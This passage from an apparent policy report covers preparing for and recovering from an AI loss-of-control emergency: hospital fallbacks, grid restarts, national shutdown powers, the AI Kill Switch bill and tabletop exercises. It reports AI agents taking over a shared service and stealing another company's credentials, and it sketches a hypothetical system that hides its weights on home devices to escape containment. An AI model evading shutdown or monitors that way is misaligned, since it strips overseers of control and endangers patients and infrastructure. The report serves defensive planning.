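| Check the records | Compare them with evidence the system could not alter | Printouts, and copies that other organizations hold |

The steps overlap in practice. The wards have to work by hand from the start, and pharmacists need to know which drug orders to trust long before anyone rebuilds a server.

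Containment is hardest to confirm if the system prepared to be contained. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves behind a small program, which follows the news and reassembles the system when authorities are relaxing containment. This is speculative, and a model running across home devices would be very slow, but the possibility is still a good reason not to reopen everything at once. For example, if authorities have cut the power but left the networks alone, Gruetzemacher suggests that they might disconnect the networks before restoring power.

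### Repairing computers that nobody is attacking

After CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024, everyone soon knew the cause and nobody resisted the repair. The company corrected the file within 78 minutes, but according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*, it took until about July 25 for more than 97 percent of the Windows computers running its software to come back online. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, returned to normal the same day. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate that the failure would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

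The CrowdStrike outage also disrupted factories, ports and emergency services. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe over the internet (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, 58 percent were back within six hours, but 8 percent took more than two days.

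*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repairs at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. About 60 percent of its 14,500 devices crashed. Most recovered after a restart, because they could then download the corrected file. Staff had to repair 729 in person, typically by starting each in a restricted mode and deleting the bad file. Many of the servers that deliver patient records load a fresh copy of a known good setup whenever they start, so restarting them was enough. Most devices were working again within 24 hours.

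ECU Health was also lucky. The update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the patient record system, and enough of the system's servers were unaffected to keep it running. Nurses had recently received mobile phones, many of which still worked, so they could keep giving medicines after the computers beside them crashed. But although staff reported the first crashes at 1:30 a.m., the executive on call did not learn of them until 3:40.

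Encryption slowed the manual repairs. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) warned that encrypted computers might need a recovery key before anyone could delete the file. Directions on Microsoft (2024) reports that organizations that had not planned for this had an expensive, hands-on recovery. Microsoft's *KB5042429* provided a tool that automated the repair, but someone still had to start each machine from it. The list of keys should also exist on paper, because a copy on a crashed server is useless.

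Restarting the computers was the quickest repair, but it would have been the most dangerous one if an adversary had still been in the network. The restarted computers recovered by accepting whatever their supplier sent next, and an agent that controlled the supplier's update system could have sent something worse. Staff would have had to keep the machines offline and repair them by hand. ECU Health repaired 729 that way in roughly a day. At that pace, fixing all 8,647 crashes would have taken about 12 days.

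### When every copy fails together

In 2017, the shipping company Maersk took ten days to rebuild its computer systems after NotPetya, a Russian cyberweapon aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and wiped the computers it reached. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which its chairman said would normally take six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Employees handled transactions manually in the meantime, and volume fell by only 20 percent. SC Media put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

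Maersk had backups of nearly all its servers, three to seven days old, but it had no backup of its domain controllers, the machines that determine who can use which system. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) explains that the company's 150 or so controllers copied their data to one another, so in theory any of them could replace the rest. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

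According to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the office there had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it to London.

Machines that keep copies of one another's data protect a company when one of them breaks, but anything that can spread through the links between them can destroy them all. The hospitals need at least one backup that no program on their network can reach, and they can't count on a power cut happening to disconnect a machine in time.

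The NotPetya attack was also obvious, so Maersk could tell which backups were clean. An agent trying to finish a task may stay hidden for longer. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a shared service for nine days before staff found the takeover, so restoring a backup three to seven days old would have preserved their access.

Restoring an older copy loses more work. Suppose the wards write 2,000 drug orders a day and the hospitals restore a copy that is ten days old, leaving staff with 20,000 orders to re-enter from paper. Ten pharmacists who each check 40 orders an hour for eight hours can handle 3,200 a day. Because 2,000 new orders also arrive each day, the backlog shrinks by only 1,200 a day and lasts nearly 17 days. With 15 pharmacists, it would last about seven. Borrowing five pharmacists might speed up recovery more than buying new servers.

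### Restarting a power grid

If a country cut its electricity to stop an AI system, it would have to restart the grid afterwards. Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Some stations, often hydroelectric ones, have batteries or diesel generators so that they can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Such a station sends power down a line to the next one, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand doesn't exceed supply. This creates separate islands of working grid, which the operators then join.

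Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. on April 28, 2025. Within about half an hour, Spain was receiving electricity from France and Morocco and starting hydroelectric plants. Portugal started two of its own power stations that afternoon, after several failed attempts. Operators restored the whole Portuguese transmission grid shortly after midnight and the Spanish one at about 4 a.m.

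They managed this in less than a day because the equipment was largely intact and the neighboring countries still had power. If those countries had also shut down to contain the same AI system, Spain would have had to rely on its own black-start stations. An adversary could also feed the operators false readings, which could lead them to connect two islands that are out of step and damage equipment. The operators would need instruments that work without the grid's control software, and a way to talk to one another without mobile phones, since the masts often have batteries for only a few hours.

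A deliberate shutdown allows some preparation. Operators could leave a few power stations running in isolation to supply hospitals and help restart the others, provided the AI system does not depend on the stations left running.

Hospitals have dependencies that are harder to see. After a ransomware attack in Dax, France, a hospital lost the digital records it needed to verify which surgical equipment was sterile, and surgeons had to cancel operations. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes this case and others in which staff could not use networked blood refrigerators, door locks or the tubes that carry samples to the laboratory. Hospitals could look for such dependencies by switching off one system at a time while everything else is working.

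### Working by hand

Dennis and colleagues report that when a cyberattack forces hospitals to use manual procedures, they do so for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. A weekend's supply of paper forms would not last that long. Tully and colleagues add that hospitals often prepare poorly for manual work, which is associated with more medical errors.

Staff may also no longer know how to use the old system. If 15 percent of nurses leave each year and their replacements have never used paper drug charts, only 44 percent will know how to use the charts after five years, and 20 percent after ten, even if nobody forgets.

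People who stay can lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall, and it covers one task over a few months.

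Aviation has longer experience with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. If nursing is similar, nurses would remember how to fill in a drug chart but might miss a wrong dose on it. Drills should therefore include some deliberate errors for staff to catch.

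The evidence that AI erodes manual skills is strong enough that planners shouldn't assume people can take over simply because they once did the work, though it doesn't show that this erosion is happening everywhere.

### Letting AI back in

The hospitals need their own conditions for restarting the agent, in addition to the supplier's. They could first let it suggest drug orders for past cases and compare its suggestions with what pharmacists had decided. It could then advise on current patients, and later place routine orders that a pharmacist approves. At each stage, the wards should keep enough trained staff to return to the previous stage.

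The records need checking before the agent uses them again. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that after an AI-caused blackout a power company might spend more effort clearing "information debris" from its management systems than making physical repairs.

A random sample is a poor way to find a few dangerous changes. If an agent altered 20 records out of 20,000, a random check of 300 would have about a 26 percent chance of finding any of them (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Checking 3,000 would raise the chance to about 95 percent, but the check would still miss most of the altered records. Pharmacists should check every order for the drugs that can kill at the wrong dose, then use samples to decide how far to trust the rest.

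The same caution applies to decisions made during recovery. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves legitimate government and people's ability to change course later. If a government restored services quickly by giving one company permanent control of them, the recovery would fail that test.

### Preparing society for the response

Gruetzemacher distinguishes resilience to impossible scenarios from resilience to containment measures. The first means blocking, in advance, the routes by which an AI system could take permanent control. Besides the physical shutdown controls described earlier, this could include monitoring genetic engineering equipment so that a system could not easily obtain a pathogen. Gruetzemacher warns that defenses designed only against human attackers may not be enough.

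Resilience to containment measures means making a shutdown survivable, with reserves of food, medicine and power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order severe containment if they know society can bear it. This would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible, which might deter an AI system that is considering an attempt to take control.

Reserves would also lower the threshold for acting on an alarm. In the earlier example, a $50 billion national shutdown was worth ordering only if the alarm had at least a 10 percent chance of being real. If reserves reduced the cost to $20 billion, a 4 percent chance would be enough. Leaders could act sooner, but they would also respond to more false alarms. A country that shut down whenever the chance was exactly 4 percent would, on average, shut down unnecessarily 24 times for each real incident.

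It is unclear whether leaders would reason this way. In the Denver plague exercise, officials noticed the food problem only after ordering people to stay at home, so food reserves would have been valuable even though officials had not waited for them before giving the order.

Outside help may also be scarce. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the United States usually sends responders and supplies into a disaster area from unaffected regions, but an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once. A wide shutdown would cause the same problem, and it could also cross borders, so one country's reserves of imported medicine depend partly on its neighbors' preparations. *Improving National Resilience Against AI Incidents* (2025), by the research organization Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), addresses national resilience from a global perspective.

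### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson makes an economic case for this preparation that holds even without a catastrophe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems more complex and faster, so that damaging incidents become routine. A country's success with AI would then depend on how much the benefits exceed the damage from accidents. Jackson finds that American, Chinese and European strategies all address AI risk, but none treats the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

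In Jackson's main illustration, one country gets advanced AI first and a rival gets it later, with accident costs 5 percent lower. The rival eventually overtakes the leader. If AI brings each country $100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader $95 billion a year, the leader keeps $5 billion a year and the rival keeps $9.75 billion. A rival that starts three years later then matches the leader's total gains a little over six years after the leader began.

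The result depends heavily on accidents consuming nearly all the benefits. If accidents cost the leader only $40 billion a year, it keeps $60 billion a year while the rival keeps $62 billion, and the rival needs 93 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents cost little. The illustration also doesn't subtract what the rival spent on becoming more resilient.

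Jackson's case is stronger where preparation helps with several hazards, as the hospitals' paper drug charts do.

### What it costs, and who pays

Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable compared with slowing AI development, which is probably true of some measures, such as printing forms or keeping an offline backup. But Gruetzemacher also says that resilience to impossible scenarios would take significant resources and that it is unclear which organizations could manage the work. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted on their results.

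Governments might hesitate because of the cost. A two-week food reserve for 340 million Americans, at $5 per person per day, would cost roughly $24 billion to fill, before storage and replacement. Sweden tells households to prepare to manage on their own for a week, which costs the government much less but means poor families must pay for their own supplies. For the hospitals, giving 2,000 nurses one eight-hour practice day annually at $50 an hour would cost $800,000 a year, four times the earlier example's combined budget for paper procedures and emergency logins.

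At that price, practice that halved the $10 million cost of an average hospital outage would pay for itself if such an outage happened more often than about once every six years. A hospital that expected one every 20 years would need another reason to practice, such as protecting patients from harm that doesn't appear in its accounts.

Jackson accepts that manual fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside AI. Managers who adopted an agent to save on staff have little reason to keep paying the people it replaced. A company may also doubt that precautions are worthwhile if a careless supplier can bring it down anyway, and much of the benefit of those precautions goes to its customers and neighbors. Jackson suggests that companies cooperate, and that governments offer technical assistance and use liability and insurance rules to reward preparation. But after the September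 2001 attacks, many people feared that private insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't estimate the losses, and losses from AI accidents are similarly hard to estimate.

A government deciding what to fund would also need to know where the weaknesses are. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI risks, how well it could cope and how well it could adapt. For manual fallbacks, a useful indicator would be the number of days in the past year that a hospital, water company or food distributor has worked without its AI systems.

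## Who in government would be in charge, and with what powers?

Hospitals can practice working without an agent, but they can't switch off somebody else's computers. In the earlier example, a copy of the hospitals' agent was running at a cloud company, and stopping it meant closing a data center that 3,000 businesses relied on. The supplier could ask the cloud company to close the data center, but only a government could order it to, and the company's lawyers would want to see the law that allowed the order.

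A national plan therefore has to settle whom developers must tell, who can declare an emergency, who can order a shutdown, and who coordinates recovery. In early December 2026 the answers were roughly these:

| | Whom developers must tell | Who can declare an emergency | Who can order a shutdown | Who coordinates recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal duty; some states require reports | The president | No law written for the purpose | FEMA and the states |
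| European Union | The EU's AI Office | Member states | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Member states, with EU help on request |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | Ministers, through emergency regulations | No law written for the purpose | A lead ministry and local services |
| China | Internet regulators | The legislature's standing committee or the State Council (the cabinet) | Internet regulators can suspend a service | Central and local governments |
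| Australia | Security agencies, for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | The governor-general, on the prime minister's advice | A minister can direct the owners of critical infrastructure | The states, with the national emergency agency |

### The United States: several candidates to lead

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how the federal government would handle hypothetical AI emergencies, looking for places where a warning would stall. It could stall at the developer, because President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share the results of safety tests but not to report a dangerous ability they noticed during development, outside a formal test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A warning could also stall inside government, where a junior official might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not see why a model's skill at AI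 research was a security problem.

Wasil and colleagues wanted regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, and an emergency preparedness office that could alert the president. The office would write plans with flowcharts and the contact details of AI companies and computing providers. In the first 48 hours of their loss-of-control scenario, the government would halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together.

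A year later, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still found gaps in the government's plans. It proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the lead agency for AI risks. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group on AI and national security, and officials would prepare contingency plans to act faster. CNAS preferred voluntary information sharing but wanted a plan for making it mandatory if companies stopped cooperating. The center is a sensible source of advice on what an agent might do next, but a less obvious choice to run an emergency, because NIST writes standards and does not give companies orders.

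More candidates emerged in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic after the government decided that the safeguards on the company's two most powerful models could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Both models went offline. The episode showed that the government could already get a model withdrawn, although it did not involve a control failure. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

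On October 4 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It began work with a 120-day clock, which would run out in February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November it discussed getting critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. The law behind the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December (Constantin 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

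The White House's AI task force does not include CISA, the agency that normally works with power companies, hospitals and other infrastructure operators on security. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble working with those operators without it. CISA's absence would matter most during recovery, when someone has to know which water company depends on which data center.

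A developer with a runaway agent could therefore reasonably call NIST's center, the Commerce Department, CISA or the task force. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October include notifying government, but a company following them would still benefit from agreeing beforehand which office to call at night.

### The kill-switch bill

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA's director, a power designed for AI emergencies. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. DHS could order any of these steps after one of four kinds of "covered incident":

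- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

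Only the second condition requires harm, so DHS could act before any occurs. The bill calls the fourth a "loss-of-control scenario" and defines that term far more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. An agent that staff could stop within a minute might meet the bill's definition.

Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work.

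The bill's scope is narrower than its triggers, because it covers a company only if training the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The hospitals' supplier, with 300 employees and 40 customers, would almost certainly not be covered. DHS could close this gap without another vote in Congress, because the bill would let it change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule and would require it to update them every year.

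It could not use that rulemaking power to change the definition of an incident, which excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did offer to customers. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and officials should not have to win that argument while agents are stealing passwords. A better exclusion would stop applying when an agent leaves the test environment.

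DHS could also give orders only to the company responsible for the system, which covers just the first step of the escalation ladder described earlier. Closing a data center where an escaped copy is running would require another law or the cloud company's consent. The bill would therefore work best in cases like OpenAI's, where the developer still controlled the computers, and worst after a full escape.

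The bill asks DHS to consider requiring companies to be able to switch services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. It also asks DHS to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't assign anyone to restore those services, so that work would probably fall to FEMA and the states.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

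### How soon would officials hear?

For now, American reporting duties come mainly from the states. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework by July. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

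The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the EU's AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the code's deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for other harms. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less inclined to delay reporting while they consult lawyers.

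OpenAI found on July 5, 2026 that agents had taken over an internal service, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. The latest date for a report depends on which discovery starts the clock:

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due if the clock starts July 5 | Report due if it starts July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | July 6 | July 21 |
| EU Code, infrastructure disruption | 2 days | July 7 | July 22 |
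| RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 10 | July 25 |
| SB 53, other critical incidents; kill-switch bill | 15 days | July 20 | August 4 |

In this case, what counts as an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. The agents began taking Hugging Face's credentials on July 11. If the July 5 takeover had counted as reportable, officials would have received a report before then under every rule except the 15-day ones. If only the confirmed attack on another company counted, even a report under the 24-hour rule would have come too late.

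Several of these rules would not have applied, because nobody's life was in danger and no infrastructure failed. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The EU Code fits better because it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it describes as people being unable to reliably direct or shut down a system. Its five-day category also includes a model that copies out its own weights.

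None of these reports automatically leads to a shutdown. California's emergency office receives them but has no power under SB 53 to stop a model. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the process was designed for regulating products, not for responding overnight.

Congress may also change who receives reports of AI incidents. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from adding new incident-reporting duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that an outline Trahan published on November 19 would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules. State and federal offices could accept the same form, sent once, so that a developer doesn't spend the first day of an emergency filling in several.

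### Britain: strong general powers, few specific ones

British ministers already have powers for unforeseen emergencies under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of food, energy, money or communications. They can do so only if existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent. Ministers could in principle use the regulations to order a data center to close. The regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them.

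Ministers did not use the act even for the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. Six days would have been too slow for most of what happened at Hugging Face. The Communications Act 2003 also lets ministers have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security, but that is a severe response to a problem with one company's model.

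A 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the gaps between these powers. In November 2026 the government announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Prime Minister Andy Burnham. This makes it clearer who leads on policy, but the committee can't shut down a model, and the law still doesn't require the person on duty at an AI company to call anyone.

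### China: an existing system with AI added

China added AI to its emergency system early. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

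The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each phase. Developers would test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. Companies that rent out computing power would watch their clusters for AI systems copying themselves, and could cut off the hardware such systems need. Developers would have a dedicated channel to the authorities, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near-misses.

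Zhang and colleagues mostly propose prevention. They compare their aims to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and their main proposal covers the first two phases. But the role they give computing providers fills a gap in the American bill, because a provider can stop a copy that the developer cannot reach.

Chinese regulators can move quickly. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. One official body warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails and important production data. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in particular regions, with the State Council's approval. China mostly lacks outside review, so a company or citizen who thought such an order was unjustified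 would have little chance of overturning it.

### Australia: powers over infrastructure

Australia has faced calls for a national AI crisis plan. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act already contains much of what such a plan would need. It covers power, water, hospitals and some data centers. Owners must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects an essential service, and must report many lesser incidents within 72 hours.

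In a serious incident that no other law can deal with, a minister can authorize orders to the owner for up to 20 days. The government can send in its own cyber specialists only if the owner is unwilling or unable to act and the prime minister and defense minister both agree. These powers could reach the cloud company in the hospitals' case, but they fit an AI developer less well, because it may own no infrastructure in Australia. A crisis plan could name the minister who would use these powers for AI and list the data centers they cover.

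### When a system runs in several countries

Suppose copies of the hospitals' agent are running in four countries. An American order to the supplier would stop every copy the supplier runs itself, wherever the computers are, but not a copy on machines that somebody else owns in Germany or Singapore. To stop that copy, the authorities there would have to find a law that applied, believe the American evidence, and act before the copy moved.

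If each of four governments has a 90 percent chance of acting within six hours, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent. With ten governments it is about 35 percent. Governments could raise these odds by agreeing in advance on what evidence is enough, so that officials in Berlin, for example, don't have to study an American statute before they act. Cloud companies that operate in many countries could also promise in their contracts to suspend a customer's machines at the request of any agency on a short list.

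The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026. Wasil and colleagues had recommended such fast communication in 2024, and CNAS urged the government to work even with adversaries on responding to incidents in real time. The channel would be most valuable if an agent in an American data center broke into a Chinese power company. To China, this would look like an attack by the United States. American officials could quickly call to explain that nobody had told the agent to do this, and to share the network addresses it was using and when the developer would shut it down.

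Chinese officials might not believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. But they could check whether the activity stopped at the promised minute. If it did, the explanation would become more plausible, though a human attacker could also stop on schedule. The two governments could make the channel more useful by testing it on minor incidents first. They would also need to name the office that answers, which would currently be difficult for Washington.

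A communication channel between two countries lets them share information but gives neither any power over the other's data centers. If one government thought the other was responding too slowly, it might try to disable the other's machines itself, which could also look like an attack.

### Could governments abuse these powers?

A government that can switch off AI systems or networks in an emergency can also do it for other reasons. Under the kill-switch bill, DHS would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred. Charles (2026) therefore overstates the danger in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, by objecting that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim." But the definition of a covered incident is worryingly loose. AI models often do things their developers did not intend, so an official with a grudge against a company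 could probably find an incident that qualifies.

Network shutdowns show how long such measures can last. India cut communications in Kashmir in August 2019, citing security. The country's Supreme Court ruled the following January that an indefinite shutdown was unlawful, and new rules that year limited each order to 15 days. But officials kept issuing new orders, and high-speed mobile internet returned to the whole region only in February 2021, 18 months after the cutoff.

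Emergency control can also expand beyond stopping a system. Wasil and colleagues thought that after a severe scare the United States would probably nationalize the development of the most advanced AI. Whatever its merits, nationalization would be a much bigger step than stopping one system, and officials shouldn't be able to take it under a shutdown law. The kill-switch bill requires the company to preserve its own weights but not to hand them over. Explicitly banning the government from using a model it has stopped would strengthen this protection.

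Critics and lawmakers usually look to narrow triggers, review and time limits to prevent abuse. They differ in how much they slow a response.

Narrow triggers cause the longest delays if they depend on harm. A rule that allowed a shutdown only after ten deaths would be hard to abuse, but it couldn't prevent those deaths. Australia's "unwilling or unable" test is a better model. An agency would first tell the developer to stop the system, and could compel a shutdown only if the developer refused or failed. This takes minutes, and it protects a company that is already doing the right thing.

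Under the kill-switch bill, review comes after DHS has issued an order. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS has five days to answer. If DHS doesn't answer, the request is refused, so a company could wait a week to hear from the same department that gave the order. The company could also petition a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The order stays in force while DHS reconsiders, which is right for the first hours because suspending it would give a runaway system time to spread.

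A judge on call could be much faster. If copies of an escaped system doubled every two hours, as in the earlier example, a six-hour wait for a judge would mean eight times as many copies, while a 30-minute wait would mean about 19 percent more. American surveillance law offers a precedent for cases where even 30 minutes is too long. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

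The kill-switch bill's worst flaw is that its orders have no end date. The bill also sets no conditions for lifting them. Officials who act early enough will often be responding to false alarms, so each order should end quickly unless someone can show why it must continue. Time limits would barely slow the response, because they apply only after an order has taken effect.

The right limit depends on the measure. At the earlier figure of $2 billion a day, splitting a country's networks for the 30 days that British emergency regulations can last would cost $60 billion. A three-day limit would hold the first order to $6 billion. The Kashmir case suggests that renewals should also get harder, with a different body approving each one. A workable scheme might look like this:

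| Measure | Who orders it | Check before it starts | First order ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one company's model | The agency's duty officer | The company has refused or failed to stop it | 3 days, with a judge's review in the first 24 hours |
| Close a data center, or all large AI clusters | A cabinet minister | A judge on call, within 30 minutes | 3 days |
| Cut networks or power across regions | The head of government | A judge on call, and two independent sources of evidence | 24 hours, with renewal by the legislature |

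The difficulty with the last row is that legislators may be unable to meet if the networks are down, and a government that wanted to keep its powers could use that as an excuse. The law could instead make the order lapse, so that operators must reconnect unless they receive a valid renewal. But if the danger were real and the legislators could not be reached, operators would have to reconnect a system that was still dangerous. A plan could reduce that risk by giving a small group of legislators from different parties a place to meet and a telephone line that doesn't depend on the networks they are voting on.

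## What have rehearsals of an AI loss of control shown?

Rehearsals have shown that decision-makers in an AI emergency would lack basic information and tools. In the exercises with published results, they could not tell who had launched an attack, which systems they could shut down, or when a problem had become a national crisis. The exercises have shown much less about which responses would work.

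### How a tabletop exercise works

Most of these rehearsals are tabletop exercises, in which decision-makers talk through an invented crisis. The organizers start with an aim, such as finding out whether the hospitals could disconnect their agent at night. They write a scenario and give each participant a role, often their real job. A facilitator describes how the crisis begins, asks what the participants will do, and adds new information at set times. Each addition, such as a call from a supplier or a report that a patient has died, should force a decision. A notetaker records who decided what, when and why. Afterwards the organizers write a report on what went wrong and what to change.

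Some exercises are much larger, such as GridEx, which the North American electricity industry holds every two years. Participants join from their own workplaces over two days. According to the SANS Institute, they receive new information in sequence and practice their own procedures, while a control team near Washington runs the exercise and collects the lessons. Executives hold a separate tabletop exercise.

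A tabletop exercise can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to order a shutdown, that nobody has the supplier's after-hours phone number, or that a decision everyone expected to take ten minutes took an hour. These are facts about the organization, and they would probably hold in a real emergency too.

An exercise can't show how likely the emergency is, because the organizers chose it. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". A tabletop exercise also can't show whether a technical measure would work. If a participant announces that the hospitals have cut off the agent, the facilitator has to decide whether they succeeded, so the outcome reflects the facilitator's opinion. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) contrasts tabletop exercises with cyber ranges, which are simulated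 networks where technical staff can try out such measures. Tabletop exercises are simpler to run and suit managers, who often have to make the decision.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published rehearsal of a loss of control. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different people over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which consists of the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the national security advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

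| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the participants had worked in government, and most of those were in the last run. The third run had one government staff member and 11 analysts. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what well-informed people would find difficult than of what a real cabinet would do.

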